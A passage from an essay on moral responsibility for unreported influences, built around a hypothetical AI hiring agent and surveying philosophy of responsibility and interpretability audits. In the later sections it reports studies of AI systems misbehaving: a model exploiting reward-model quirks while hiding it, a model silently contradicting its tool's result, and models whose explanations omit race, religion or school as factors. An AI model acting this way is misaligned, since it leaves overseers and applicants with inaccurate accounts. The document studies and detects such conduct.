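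Long-range methods have worked better in experiments. Participants showed less bias on tests after seeing pictures of people who contradict a stereotype. In another study, participants made a specific plan to respond especially fast when Muslim names appeared with words about peace. They then responded to those pairs about as fast as to pairs of Scottish names and peaceful words. Holroyd cautions that a plan designed for a test may not help outside it, but people who planned to show warmth sat closer to a member of a stigmatised group.

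A person will use these methods only if she suspects she is biased. Holroyd also argues that people can influence their biases without knowing it. People who reject prejudice only because they think it is wrong show less bias than people who also worry about disapproval, even when a demanding task leaves them little chance to control their responses. Holroyd therefore thinks a person can be responsible for the additional bias that results from caring about fairness in the wrong way or being too easily satisfied that she is fair.

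This supports blame less strongly than the argument from long-range control does. The people who care about fairness for its own sake may differ in other ways that explain their lower bias. Even if their values reduce it, someone unaware of this effect cannot use it to correct herself. Holroyd replies that requiring people to be aware of every influence on their actions would excuse nearly everyone, but Levy's consciousness thesis does not require such complete awareness.

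In *Implicit Bias, Moods, and Moral Responsibility*, Madva takes a position between these two. He argues that responsibility comes in degrees, and that people who are partly aware of their biases are partly responsible for them. This fits Hahn's finding that participants could often predict the pattern of their biases but misjudged the strength of those biases.

### What a role requires someone to know

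Washington and Kelly, in *Who's Responsible for This?*, imagine a hiring committee that interviews only white candidates, although equally qualified people of other backgrounds have applied. One member is openly racist. The other two sincerely oppose racism but have the same implicit biases without knowing it. One is from 1980, when nobody had done the relevant research. The other is from 2014 and has vaguely heard of implicit bias, but has never looked into it or taken precautions, such as removing names from CVs.

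Washington and Kelly blame the member from 2014 considerably more than the one from 1980. They hold that ignorance excuses people unless they are responsible for it, and that people's roles partly determine what they ought to know. Ignorance doesn't excuse a student who misses an exam because he never checked the date, or a doctor who loses a patient because she hasn't kept up with new treatments.

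The same can be true of facts about oneself. Nobody can feel their own cholesterol level, and in Shakespeare's day nobody could measure it. Today, taking responsibility for one's health can include having it measured. Washington and Kelly call their view *externalist* because it holds that a person's responsibility depends partly on knowledge available outside her own head.

One objection is that people have always known that prejudice can be hidden, so the member from 1980 should have been on her guard. Washington and Kelly reply that she might have suspected something, but could not have known what was distorting her judgement or which remedies would work. Another objection is that their view penalises people who inform themselves, since learning about implicit bias makes them responsible for dealing with it. Washington and Kelly accept this for people in general, but not for those in roles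 such as hiring and teaching, who have a duty to know about implicit bias even if they have read nothing about it. Rettler and Rettler extend the duty to everyone, arguing that people ought to eradicate implicit biases because these prevent them from meeting other duties about what to believe.

Holroyd (2015), in *Implicit bias, awareness and imperfect cognitions*, rejects Washington and Kelly's externalist condition. Washington and Kelly's example leaves it uncertain whether available knowledge is enough for responsibility. A finding in a psychology journal gives a committee member no reason to look for it if he has never heard of the subject. The member from 2014 had heard of it, so he also had a reason to investigate, and that may be why he seems more to blame.

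### Tracing and negligence

A person can be responsible for her ignorance in two ways. The first is *tracing*, which grounds responsibility for a present act in an earlier choice that led to it. Washington and Kelly give the example of Cate, who sleepwalks after taking a large dose of the sleeping pill Ambien and eats the cookies that her roommate made for a bake sale. She has often done such things on the drug, and she knows it. The reasoning has four steps:

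1. When Cate ate the cookies, she neither knew what she was doing nor controlled it.
2. She was in that state because she had taken the pill.
3. When she took the pill, she was awake and knew what it was likely to lead to.
4. She is therefore responsible for eating the cookies, through her choice to take the pill.

If this had been her first dose and nobody had warned her, the third step would fail and she would have an excuse. In hiring, tracing would apply to a manager who hears that her choices look skewed and decides not to check.

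*Negligence* doesn't require a choice of this kind. A person is negligent if she ought to have taken a precaution, could have taken it, and didn't, even if it never crossed her mind. She is responsible for the resulting harm if the precaution would have prevented it. Tracing can explain the doctor's responsibility if she deliberately stopped reading about new treatments. But if she gradually lost the habit without noticing, there may be no choice to trace her responsibility to, and the case against her depends on negligence.

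Philosophers also disagree about what such a person is to blame for. In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith discussed "benighting" acts, earlier failures that leave people ignorant later. Washington and Kelly hold the doctor responsible both for failing to keep up and for each patient she harms as a result. If she were responsible only for failing to keep up, she would be no more to blame than an equally careless doctor whose patients happened not to need the new treatment.

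### The regress objection

The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have pressed a problem for tracing. Suppose a committee member is unaware of his bias, and is to blame only if he is to blame for failing to check. If he didn't realise that he ought to check, he is to blame for that failure only if he is to blame for not realising it, perhaps because he ignored some training material. But he may not have known that the material mattered either. The chain ends only at something he did while knowing it was wrong. Often there may be no such act, and other people can rarely tell whether there was. Rosen concludes that we should seldom be confident that anyone deserves blame.

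The simplest reply is that the chain leading back to a knowing wrong is sometimes short. A manager may read a warning, know that she ought to act on it, and put it off until after the interviews. This reply relies on the same principle as the objection, so it works only when the person knowingly did something wrong.

Another reply is that ignorance can show a lack of concern, as The Philosophers' Magazine suggests about negligent people. Holroyd cites a similar point from Arpaly, who thinks that people who keep prejudiced beliefs despite plenty of contrary evidence are seldom making an honest mistake. If ignorance reflects indifference, we can blame people for it without finding an earlier wrong. But this reply doesn't justify blaming people who care about fairness and still fail to discover a bias.

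A third reply is that blame need not begin with knowing wrongdoing. Sher, for example, holds that a person can be to blame for failing to notice something, even if she never chose that failure. Defenders of the regress will ask how she could have checked if checking never occurred to her. One answer is that people can have an ability and fail to use it. A proofreader who misses an obvious misspelling could have caught it, although she didn't choose to let it through. This makes it fair to expect better of her, but philosophers can still disagree about whether she deserves blame in addition to having a duty to put things right.

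Zheng, in *Three Studies That No Moral Philosopher Should Ignore*, avoids the regress by setting blame aside. She distinguishes attributability from accountability, so someone can have a duty to compensate victims or change a policy even if the bias doesn't reflect on them as a moral agent. Gauthier, in *Implicit Bias and Philosophy, Volume 2*, compares this to strict liability in law, under which people can be liable without a guilty state of mind. Zheng's argument is partly practical. In one study, participants showed more bias against Black faces than Asian faces when the setting was a classroom, but more against Asian faces when it was a basketball court. If bias varies this much with the setting, it is very hard to tell how far it influenced one person's decision on one occasion.

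The regress objection doesn't affect a duty to repair, because that duty need not depend on blame. But Zheng's proposal may be hard to put into practice. *Consequences of attributing discrimination to implicit vs. explicit bias* reports four studies in which people held discriminators less accountable when the researchers attributed the discrimination to implicit bias. Zheng's view also needs a way to decide who should bear which burdens. One reasonable basis is whether someone had a fair chance to discover and correct the influence.

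### When there is a duty to find out

A duty to find out requires some warning sign, because nobody can investigate every possible influence on every decision. The warning can be specific, such as a complaint or a suspicious pattern in the results, or general, such as knowing that a certain kind of judgement often goes wrong. The committee member from 2014 had only a general warning. In the hiring case, nobody suspects the agent of favouring certain schools, but people who know that training can leave unintended preferences have a general warning too.

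A duty to find out also requires a test that can detect the influence. A hiring committee member could take the race IAT, but *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* explains that researchers still dispute what it measures. He could learn little from his result about whether bias had affected a particular decision. Removing names from CVs is more useful, because then the names can't influence him, whether or not he is biased. A precaution can therefore sometimes replace a test, though it doesn't help applicants whom the committee has already rejected.

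Finally, the burden of finding out must be reasonable given how likely and serious the harm is. Washington and Kelly think the duty falls first on people such as recruiters and teachers, partly because their decisions affect so many others. An agent that screens every application can make the same mistake each time, which justifies more testing than a single decision would. Whoever has the duty also needs some way to act on what she finds, or at least to tell someone who can.

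The two hidden influences in the hiring case need different tests:

| | Preference for certain schools | Altered note |
|---|---|---|
| Possible warning sign | Most applicants marked "interview" come from a few schools | The note makes a sweeping claim without citing any cases |
| Test | Submit the same application twice, changing only the school | Compare the note with its earlier versions |
| What the agent would need | Permission to rerun applications, and a record of the verdicts | Access to the earlier versions |
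| Correction | Hide the schools' names or retrain the agent | Restore the original wording |

An agent with these resources could find both influences without direct access to either. According to *A Patchier Picture Still*, Holroyd thinks people learn about their implicit attitudes only by observing their own behaviour. The paper replies that Hahn's participants predicted their behaviour before they could observe it. But observation is enough for a duty to find out. If the verdict changes when only the school's name changes, the agent has evidence of the preference, even if it could not have reported it when asked for its reasons.

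The hiring agent does not have these resources. It cannot compare applications or recover the note's original wording, though perhaps it should point out that the note is sweeping. If it can have duties at all, they are limited to running the tests it can run and passing on the warnings it can give. Only people who can compare its decisions, read the earlier notes or retrain it can find and correct the remaining influences. They still have a duty to check when an agent assures them that it has found no bias.

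## Could the artificial agent itself be responsible, and which part of it?

Lack of awareness can excuse the hiring agent only if the agent, or some part of it, can be responsible in the first place. A stone that breaks a window needs no excuse, because a stone cannot be responsible for anything. Many philosophers doubt that an artificial agent or any part of it can be responsible, because the agent may have no experiences.

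### The Extension Argument

In *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, Bernáth (2021) counts an agent as morally responsible if others could in principle appropriately blame or praise it for how it met its obligations. He gives two reasons to think that an agent without experiences could not be responsible in this sense. First, blame is meant to make wrongdoers feel guilt or shame, which such an agent cannot feel. Second, the agent would not understand why moral rules matter. A care robot might follow every rule about treating patients kindly without knowing, as people do from experience, how much neglect hurts.

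Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jaap Hage, think that an agent without experiences could be responsible anyway. Bernáth reconstructs their reasoning as the *Extension Argument*:

1. *No difference.* Highly developed agents without experiences do not differ from adult humans in any underlying way that matters for responsibility.
2. *Consequences.* If there is no such difference, the overall results should decide whether we hold either of them responsible.
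3. *Possibility.* It could turn out that holding such agents responsible has good results overall.
4. *Sufficiency.* If holding a kind of being responsible has good results overall, beings of that kind are responsible.

It follows that agents without experiences could turn out to be morally responsible.

The first premise rests on Hage's argument that the experience of intending to do something plays no part in making a person do it, because science has found only physical causes for physical events. If people are responsible even though their experiences never cause their actions, a machine's lack of experience should not count against it. Hage's claim is much stronger than the claim that people sometimes act on processes they are unaware of. The other premises draw most heavily on Dennett, who thinks that we hold people responsible because they behave better when we do.

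Bernáth objects that Hage and Dennett use science to overrule a widely shared moral conviction, that experience matters for responsibility, but then rely on a less widely shared conviction of their own, that results should decide who is responsible. They could reply that moral convictions are reliable unless science defeats them, and that science has defeated only the one about experience. But the scientific case would then have to be very strong, and Bernáth thinks Hage's reasoning would equally show that experiences do not exist, because science explains how the brain produces experiences no better than it explains how experiences could move the body. If experiences did not exist, it would be hard to say what makes any result good or bad.

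He also doubts that anyone could find out whether holding machines responsible has good results, since philosophers don't even agree whether holding humans responsible does. His objection to the fourth premise seems the most damaging. People decide whether someone is responsible for a harm by asking what happened before and during it, not what blaming the person would achieve. If the fourth premise were true, the hiring agent's responsibility for a rejection on Tuesday could depend on how well blame works later.

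Even if the argument succeeded, it might not cover the hiring agent. Hage requires an agent to be able to consider its possible responsibility when it decides. He thinks an agent can do this only if its aims go beyond a single task, such as making one kind of administrative decision. An agent that only screens applications has no wider aims.

Bernáth suggests that supporters of machine responsibility start from social practice instead. If people came to blame artificial agents as they blame each other, that practice might be enough to make the agents responsible. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly treats agency as a status that people give one another, and a system's capacities as secondary. This approach could explain a change in people's attitudes but gives them no reason to make it. Bernáth adds that people may be unable to blame something without also regarding it as having experiences.

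### Moral agency without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) identifies four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that each could exist without experience. Her argument does not rely on consequences or on the claim that experience causes nothing.

*Action* requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and the main theories of belief don't say that it must. *Moral concepts* are a harder case, because some of them concern feelings. But an agent that had never felt pain could still know that people try to avoid it, how it changes their behaviour and that causing it is usually wrong. *Responsiveness to moral reasons* means noticing what matters morally in a situation, treating it as a reason and changing one's decision accordingly. Feelings often help people do this but can also mislead them,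 and people sometimes act on a reason without feeling moved by it. *Moral understanding* is the ability to explain why an act is wrong and to apply the explanation to new cases. A man can understand why a woman's treatment at work is wrong without having had her experience.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz replies that a moral agent does not need to have felt every kind of pain, but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Semler concedes that the people in her examples all have experiences of some kind, which makes her conclusion partly speculative. She asks her opponents to consider a being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. It harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible.

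Bernáth would say that this agent cannot feel guilt. Semler accepts that praising an agent that feels nothing in order to make it happy would be pointless, and blaming it in order to make it suffer seems equally pointless. So they partly disagree about whether responsibility requires the possibility of hostile blame. If it doesn't, such an agent could still be answerable, in that it owes an explanation, and accountable in the sense of having a duty to repair, for example through compensation.

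Semler's argument is of limited help with background processes. She takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency, and she asks only what it takes to be a moral agent, not when such an agent is responsible for a particular act. An agent with all four capacities could still have an excuse for an influence it had no access to.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models are agents in the sense that responsibility requires. A model calculates probabilities for the next token, and the system usually then picks a token partly at random. Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice, that the meaning of a model's output comes from people, and that the model has no commitments of its own. He is right that a random draw doesn't give a system control over what it does. But the fact that a model calculates probabilities doesn't show that it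 can't respond to reasons, any more than the fact that a brain is a network of cells shows that a person can't.

### Knowing that the act is one's own

In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) ask whether artificial systems meet the two usual conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. Like Fischer and Ravizza, they understand control as responsiveness to reasons. A machine could show this responsiveness by calling a lifeguard when it detects a swimmer's shouts and waving arms.

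To meet the knowledge condition for a wrong act, an agent must be aware of what it is doing, whether the act is wrong, its likely consequences and at least one permissible alternative. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that a machine could in principle represent all this. They reject the view that a machine's internal states have meaning only because people give it to them. On the kind of theory they favour, a state represents something if it reliably corresponds to that thing and the system has learned to use the correspondence to succeed at a task. Such a theory would also answer Keshet's point about derived meaning.

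However, they too quickly treat information that guides a machine's behaviour as personally available in Levy's sense. The pain direction changed the choices of Ferrara's models, but the models almost never named it. A machine may be able to meet the knowledge condition in principle, but a particular agent can fail to meet it for a particular influence.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller add that a responsible agent must be aware of the act as something that *it itself* is doing. They think this requirement explains much of the reluctance to hold machines responsible. In their example, Marta takes a COVID-19 test that changes the colour of an infected person's nose. She is infected, but the lighting in her room hides the change, so she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she does not realise that she is that Marta, she learns that Marta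 is doing something wrong but not that she herself is.

More information of the ordinary kind would not help. They imagine two robots, C3PO and R2D2, that know every fact about their surroundings, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. Neither robot could work out from these facts alone which of the two it is. A name tag stored in a robot's memory would not be enough either.

Philosophers disagree about what would be enough for first-person thought. Some explain it by appeal to experience, and on their view an agent without experiences would fail the requirement. Sebastián has tried to explain it through the role that certain states play in keeping an organism alive, a role that a machine might imitate. Others deny that first-person thought is special. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that whether a machine can be responsible depends on which account is right.

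The hiring agent can write "I rejected this applicant", but it might have learned to use "I" from human text without having first-person thoughts. Even if it has such thoughts, it is like Levy's nurse with the mislabelled vial, because it knows that it is rejecting an applicant but not that it is penalising the applicant for the schools they attended.

### Three candidates for the responsible unit

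First-person awareness also requires something for "I" to refer to. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that asking what "the AI" wants or knows assumes that the phrase refers to something unified enough to want or know anything. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways of drawing the AI's boundary, from a network's weights to the model together with its surrounding software. The choice of boundary affects responsibility because, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?*, people hold individuals responsible for their own actions, not those of others.

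#### The speaking character

A language model can play many characters, and developers usually train it to play a helpful assistant by default. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that the mind people meet in a conversation belongs to the character, which the user and one or more models sustain together. The character is a natural candidate for responsibility because people ask it questions and it gives the reasons.

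*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how training gives the assistant a special place in the network. It compares a finished model with its *base model*, an earlier version trained only to predict text. Both read a message from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and whose pain was gone. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in the finished model's J-lens readout before the end of the user's sentence. The base model's readout at the same point contained words such as "pain" and "feels". When the finished model was told to play someone else, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in its readout as its turn began, but they didn't appear when it was playing Claude.

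The base model, however, already had a workspace, which did not favour any one point of view. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the workspace comes before anything like a self and is separable from it. What the assistant can report therefore depends on a structure that existed before the assistant did. If the hiring agent's assistant character cannot detect the preference for certain schools, the limit may lie in the network, and the character's honesty or concern for fairness would not remove it.

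The preference itself might still belong to the character. An investigator could test this by having the network play a different recruiter and seeing whether the preference disappears. In one model that researchers had trained to misbehave, words such as "fake" and "trick" were most prominent in the readout when the model's answer opened with "I". Gurnee and colleagues cautiously suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity.

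#### The whole network

If the network is the responsible unit, the preference is part of that unit wherever it is stored. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons that the philosopher David Chalmers gives against identifying an individual mind with a model: a model is an abstract mathematical function, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. For example, the same network may screen job applications for one customer and write love poems for another.

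A narrower option is the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Jonathan Birch argues that even this is too loosely connected to be a lasting individual, because little more than the transcript links one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads carry far more than the transcript. By their count, when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They consider the virtual instance a strong candidate for a mind, along with two others defined partly by the character the model is playing.

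If each application is a separate conversation, the virtual instance that rejected the applicant existed only for that application. It had the preference, because the preference is in the weights. If the applicant complains a week later, another instance will answer and will have to learn about the rejection from the records, as an outsider would.

#### The whole system

The hiring agent also includes software outside the network. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "agent" for the software that coordinates everything else, and treats the language model as an outside service it calls. The paper assigns the agent ultimate responsibility for protecting users from harm. The whole system, including its memory notes, filters and nightly program, is the only candidate that contains everything that produced the rejection, but its parts may be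 too loosely connected to form one agent.

| Candidate | Preference for certain schools | Altered note | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking character | Its own only if the preference comes and goes with the character | Came from outside | Depends on a network that it cannot inspect |
| Whole network | Its own | Came from outside | Behaves too differently across conversations to have one set of attitudes |
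| Whole system | Its own | Its own | May be a collection of parts and not an agent |

### A company and its spokesperson

A company acts through many parts. Suppose a clothing company's spokesperson tells journalists, in good faith, that the company doesn't buy cloth from a certain factory, when its purchasing department does. The company still bought the cloth. Similarly, "the agent didn't know" may mean only that the agent's reporting layer had no access to the information. If so, an agent's inability to report an influence would not by itself excuse the agent as a whole.

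The purchase counts as the company's act because the department works under company policy, managers can demand its records, and it has to stop buying from the factory if the directors tell it to. The parts of the hiring agent's network may be connected in a similar way, if the network weighs a school's name together with the applicant's experience. The nightly program has hardly any such connection to the network. The network has no way to check what the program changed or to override it, so the program is more like an outside printer that garbles the company's files. The whole system caused the rejection, but that does not make it a single agent that rejected the applicant. It would come closer to being one if the network could read earlier versions of the notes and reverse a bad rewrite.

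Companies also differ from artificial agents in having human members. Semler notes that many philosophers treat companies as moral agents but not as conscious, but that someone who thinks moral agency requires experience can point to the experiences of a company's members. Members can also understand what the company is doing. Somebody in the purchasing department knew where the cloth came from and could have seen why that mattered, whereas perhaps no part of the hiring agent represents its preference as a preference, or as unfair. The analogy therefore supports holding an agent responsible for things its spokesperson doesn't know, but gives much less support for holding it responsible for things that no part of it understands.

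### Would it be fair to blame the speaking part?

When people are unhappy with an agent, they usually target the part that talks, for example by scolding, retraining or replacing it. This can be unfair to that part only if it has *moral status*, meaning that its interests count for their own sake.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in their commentary for Eleos AI Research, think the workspace findings are a reason to take this possibility more seriously. They remain highly uncertain whether language models have experiences, but they consider the view that access could matter morally even without experience, because a system can use accessible information in flexible, controlled thought. They cite a later paper in which Levy argues that access could ground moral status by making information available to the processes that constitute the agent.

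The Eleos paper does not claim that any model has moral status. It leaves open which entity, if any, would have experiences. This might be each step of computation, or the instance that lasts for a conversation. The paper also says that finding out whether models have states that feel good or bad is important, since merely thinking something is bad doesn't feel bad.

But if access gives the speaking part its moral status, and so makes it open to blame, then blaming it for the preference for certain schools would be unfair, because the preference lies outside that access. It would be like cutting the spokesperson's pay for a contract that the purchasing department signed in secret. The speaking part could still deserve criticism for its own conduct, such as claiming to have checked for bias when it had run no test.

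Semler points out that an agent could also be responsible without having moral status, if moral status requires experiences and the agent has none. On the access view, the speaking part could have moral status without being responsible for what the rest of the network does, as a small child has moral status without being responsible for much.

Penalties raise a further problem. In the same set of commentaries, Dehaene and Naccache note that a conversation leaves no lasting change in Claude's connections, and they think Claude probably lacks any sense of being a continuing self. A penalty after a complaint would therefore fall on an instance with no memory of the rejection. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that an agent can be blameworthy for an act even if the agent ceases to exist right after it, but they accept that identity over time matters for deciding whom to punish.

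### Correction without blame

People could avoid these problems by correcting the agent without blaming it. Bernáth describes a woman who reacts to blame by saying that she sees why her act was wrong and will do better, but feels no guilt. He thinks that unless she had done something evil, people would wonder whether blaming her had any point, since explaining what was wrong would apparently have been enough. Bernáth uses the case to show that blame aims at guilt. The woman's response is also roughly what an employer needs from an artificial agent, which has to make better decisions but doesn't have to feel remorse.

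In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders held that an artificial agent can be accountable for a moral action without being responsible for it, and that people can impose penalties on it that are not meant to deter it or make it suffer. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) objects that swatting a fly would then count as holding the fly responsible. This is a good reason not to call such penalties a form of responsibility, but it does not count against correcting the agent.

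Correction avoids the unfairness of blame because it doesn't imply that the speaking part was at fault. It could still harm the speaking part, if that part has interests and the correction involves shutting it down or changing its character. Correction would then need the kind of justification people give for quarantining someone who caught a disease through no fault of their own. The danger must be real, and there must be no gentler measure that would work as well.

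In the hiring case, gentler measures would work better. Training the assistant to apologise, or replacing it with another character, might leave both hidden influences in place. Hiding the schools' names and restoring the original note would deal with both without changing the assistant. The rejected applicant would still need an explanation and a fresh decision, and the agent cannot be relied on to notice that either is needed.

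## How can influences inside a neural network be inspected?

The simplest way to find an influence that an agent doesn't report is to change one thing in its input and see whether its decision changes. This doesn't require access to the inside of the network, so an employer who leases the hiring agent could do it. Methods that read activations can help explain how an influence works, and sometimes point to one that nobody had thought to test, but their results are easier to misread.

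### Changing one feature of the input

Suppose an investigator takes 1,000 applications and makes two copies of each. One copy names a favoured school, and the other names a comparable school outside the favoured group. Nothing else differs. The agent marks 40% of the first copies "interview" but only 31% of the second. These invented results break down as follows:

| | Other school: interview | Other school: reject |
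|---|---|---|
| **Favoured school: interview** | 290 | 110 |
| **Favoured school: reject** | 20 | 580 |

The agent treated both copies alike in 870 cases, so the evidence lies in the 130 pairs where the verdict flipped. Some flips would happen anyway, because the agent's output is partly random. But random flips should go about equally in both directions. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how lopsided they are:

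$$\chi^2 = \frac{(110-20)^2}{110+20} \approx 62$$

If the flips were random, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so a value of 62 almost rules out chance. The investigator then reads the explanations for the 130 flipped pairs and finds that the agent gave the school as a reason in three, or about 2%.

This proves that the choice of school changes the agent's verdicts and that the agent's explanations almost always leave it out. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or on any theory of how the network works. But it doesn't show that the agent is unable to report the influence, since the form might allow only one reason. It also doesn't show which feature of the school matters. The name might suggest good teaching or be a clue to an applicant's race or family income, and whether the preference is unfair depends partly on which.

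A result for 1,000 applications also doesn't establish why the agent rejected one particular person. To find that out, the investigator would have to run that person's application many times with each school. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used repeated runs of this kind to explain individual mistakes. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of numbers that a short program would produce in 26 of 30 attempts. It made the mistake once in 30 attempts when the program's inputs were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently led to the mistake.

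An agent can be trained to predict which edits would have changed its answer, which might save an investigator effort. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of thousands of such edits, and the models became much better at predicting how new edits would affect their own behaviour. But a different model trained on the same records predicted these effects just as well. The improvement seems to have come from learning how the model tends to behave, which an outsider can learn too.

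### Input tests on real models

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes a test similar to the invented one. The researchers took real CVs without names and added a line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly white. Several open models invited more of the applicants linked to the historically Black colleges.

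In related tests, the researchers varied the applicant's apparent race or gender directly. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped on 63 CVs, and its written reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the prompt. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, four open models treated Black and white applicants almost alike. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants, although the prompt still included the warning. An employer would therefore learn little from a test that didn't use its own prompts and job adverts.

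Someone also has to think of the feature to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this step. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might matter, then writes paired versions of many more applications with each feature strengthened or removed. A feature counts as an unreported influence if it shifts decisions significantly and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

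One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Most of the unreported influences it found in hiring shifted the interview rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish for a job that didn't require it. In a loan case, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when one sentence about the applicant's religion changed. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

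To measure how often the method works, Arcuschin and colleagues planted 40 secret preferences in a model's instructions and found 34. They missed the other six because the program that checked the explanations misclassified ordinary financial remarks as admissions of the preference. The method can find only features that the proposing model generates. A change to the text may also alter more than the intended feature, and the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed features in a quality check for this reason.

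A strong influence can be easy to find even if it affects few people. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test in which a language model queried medical prediction models to find planted flaws. In all three runs, it found a flaw that greatly changed predictions for only 1% of patients. It missed a much milder flaw that affected 18%.

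### Probes and sparse features

An input test shows that the school matters but not how the network uses it. To study that, an investigator needs the network's activations.

A *linear probe* is the cheapest tool. The investigator collects activations from cases with known labels, such as applications that do and do not name a favoured school, and fits a formula that predicts the label:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

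Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability $p$. If the probe predicts well on new cases, the activation contains the information.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Any model that has processed a CV will probably have the school's name somewhere in its activations, so a probe could detect favoured schools just as accurately in an agent with no preference among them. A probe also detects only one thing, which the investigator must choose in advance.

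*Sparse autoencoders* remove the need to choose. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. A sparse one learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0, \text{ most } f_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, called a *feature*, and $f_i$ is its strength in this activation. The formula resembles the one for the J-space, except that training finds these directions. To learn what a feature represents, someone has to read the texts that activate it most strongly and suggest a label. The label may be wrong or too broad, and the dictionary may lack a feature for the concept that matters.

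*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example of such a gap. It examines a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model believed that reward models have quirks, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and it exploited these quirks while hiding that it was doing so. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text produced features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

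### Tracing the causes of one output

An *attribution graph* is a diagram showing which features contributed to a particular output. Researchers start from the output and use rates of change, like those behind the J-lens, to estimate each feature's contribution. They then estimate how much earlier features contributed to those features.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to study a misleading report. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number. The graph showed that a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while Claude was reading the problem, and that it influenced the final answer more than the feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. Claude seems to have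 worked out the answer in advance and trusted it over the tool.

An investigator could use a graph like this to tell whether the school's name affected the hiring agent's verdict through a general judgement of the applicant's ability or led straight to "interview". But each graph covers one output on one input, so the investigator would need many of them to describe a standing preference. The graph also leaves out any features missing from the dictionary, and its estimates of cause and effect still need checking.

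### Descriptions in sentences

Two newer methods turn activations into ordinary prose. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. One, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them together to make the rebuilding error as small as possible:

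$$\text{error} = \text{mean}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals, so the descriptions must carry a good deal of information about them.

The method has helped explain at least one real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. For one prompt, which mentioned vodka, the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker before that word appeared and well before the model answered. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

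The descriptions also contain made-up claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could check these claims against the text, which isn't possible for claims about what a model suspects. They also acknowledge that the verbalizer might infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

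*Activation oracles* answer questions about a model's activations instead of writing open descriptions of them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training language models to take another model's activations as input, along with a question such as whether the user is a doctor. An investigator can then ask directly about a suspected influence, but the question itself can prompt a plausible guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. If an investigator asked whether the hiring agent was favouring a school, the oracle might reconstruct text from the CV and guess from it, as any outsider with the CV could.

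An oracle's negative answer is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can learn to miss particular concepts even when the activation contains them.

### Why an intervention is stronger evidence

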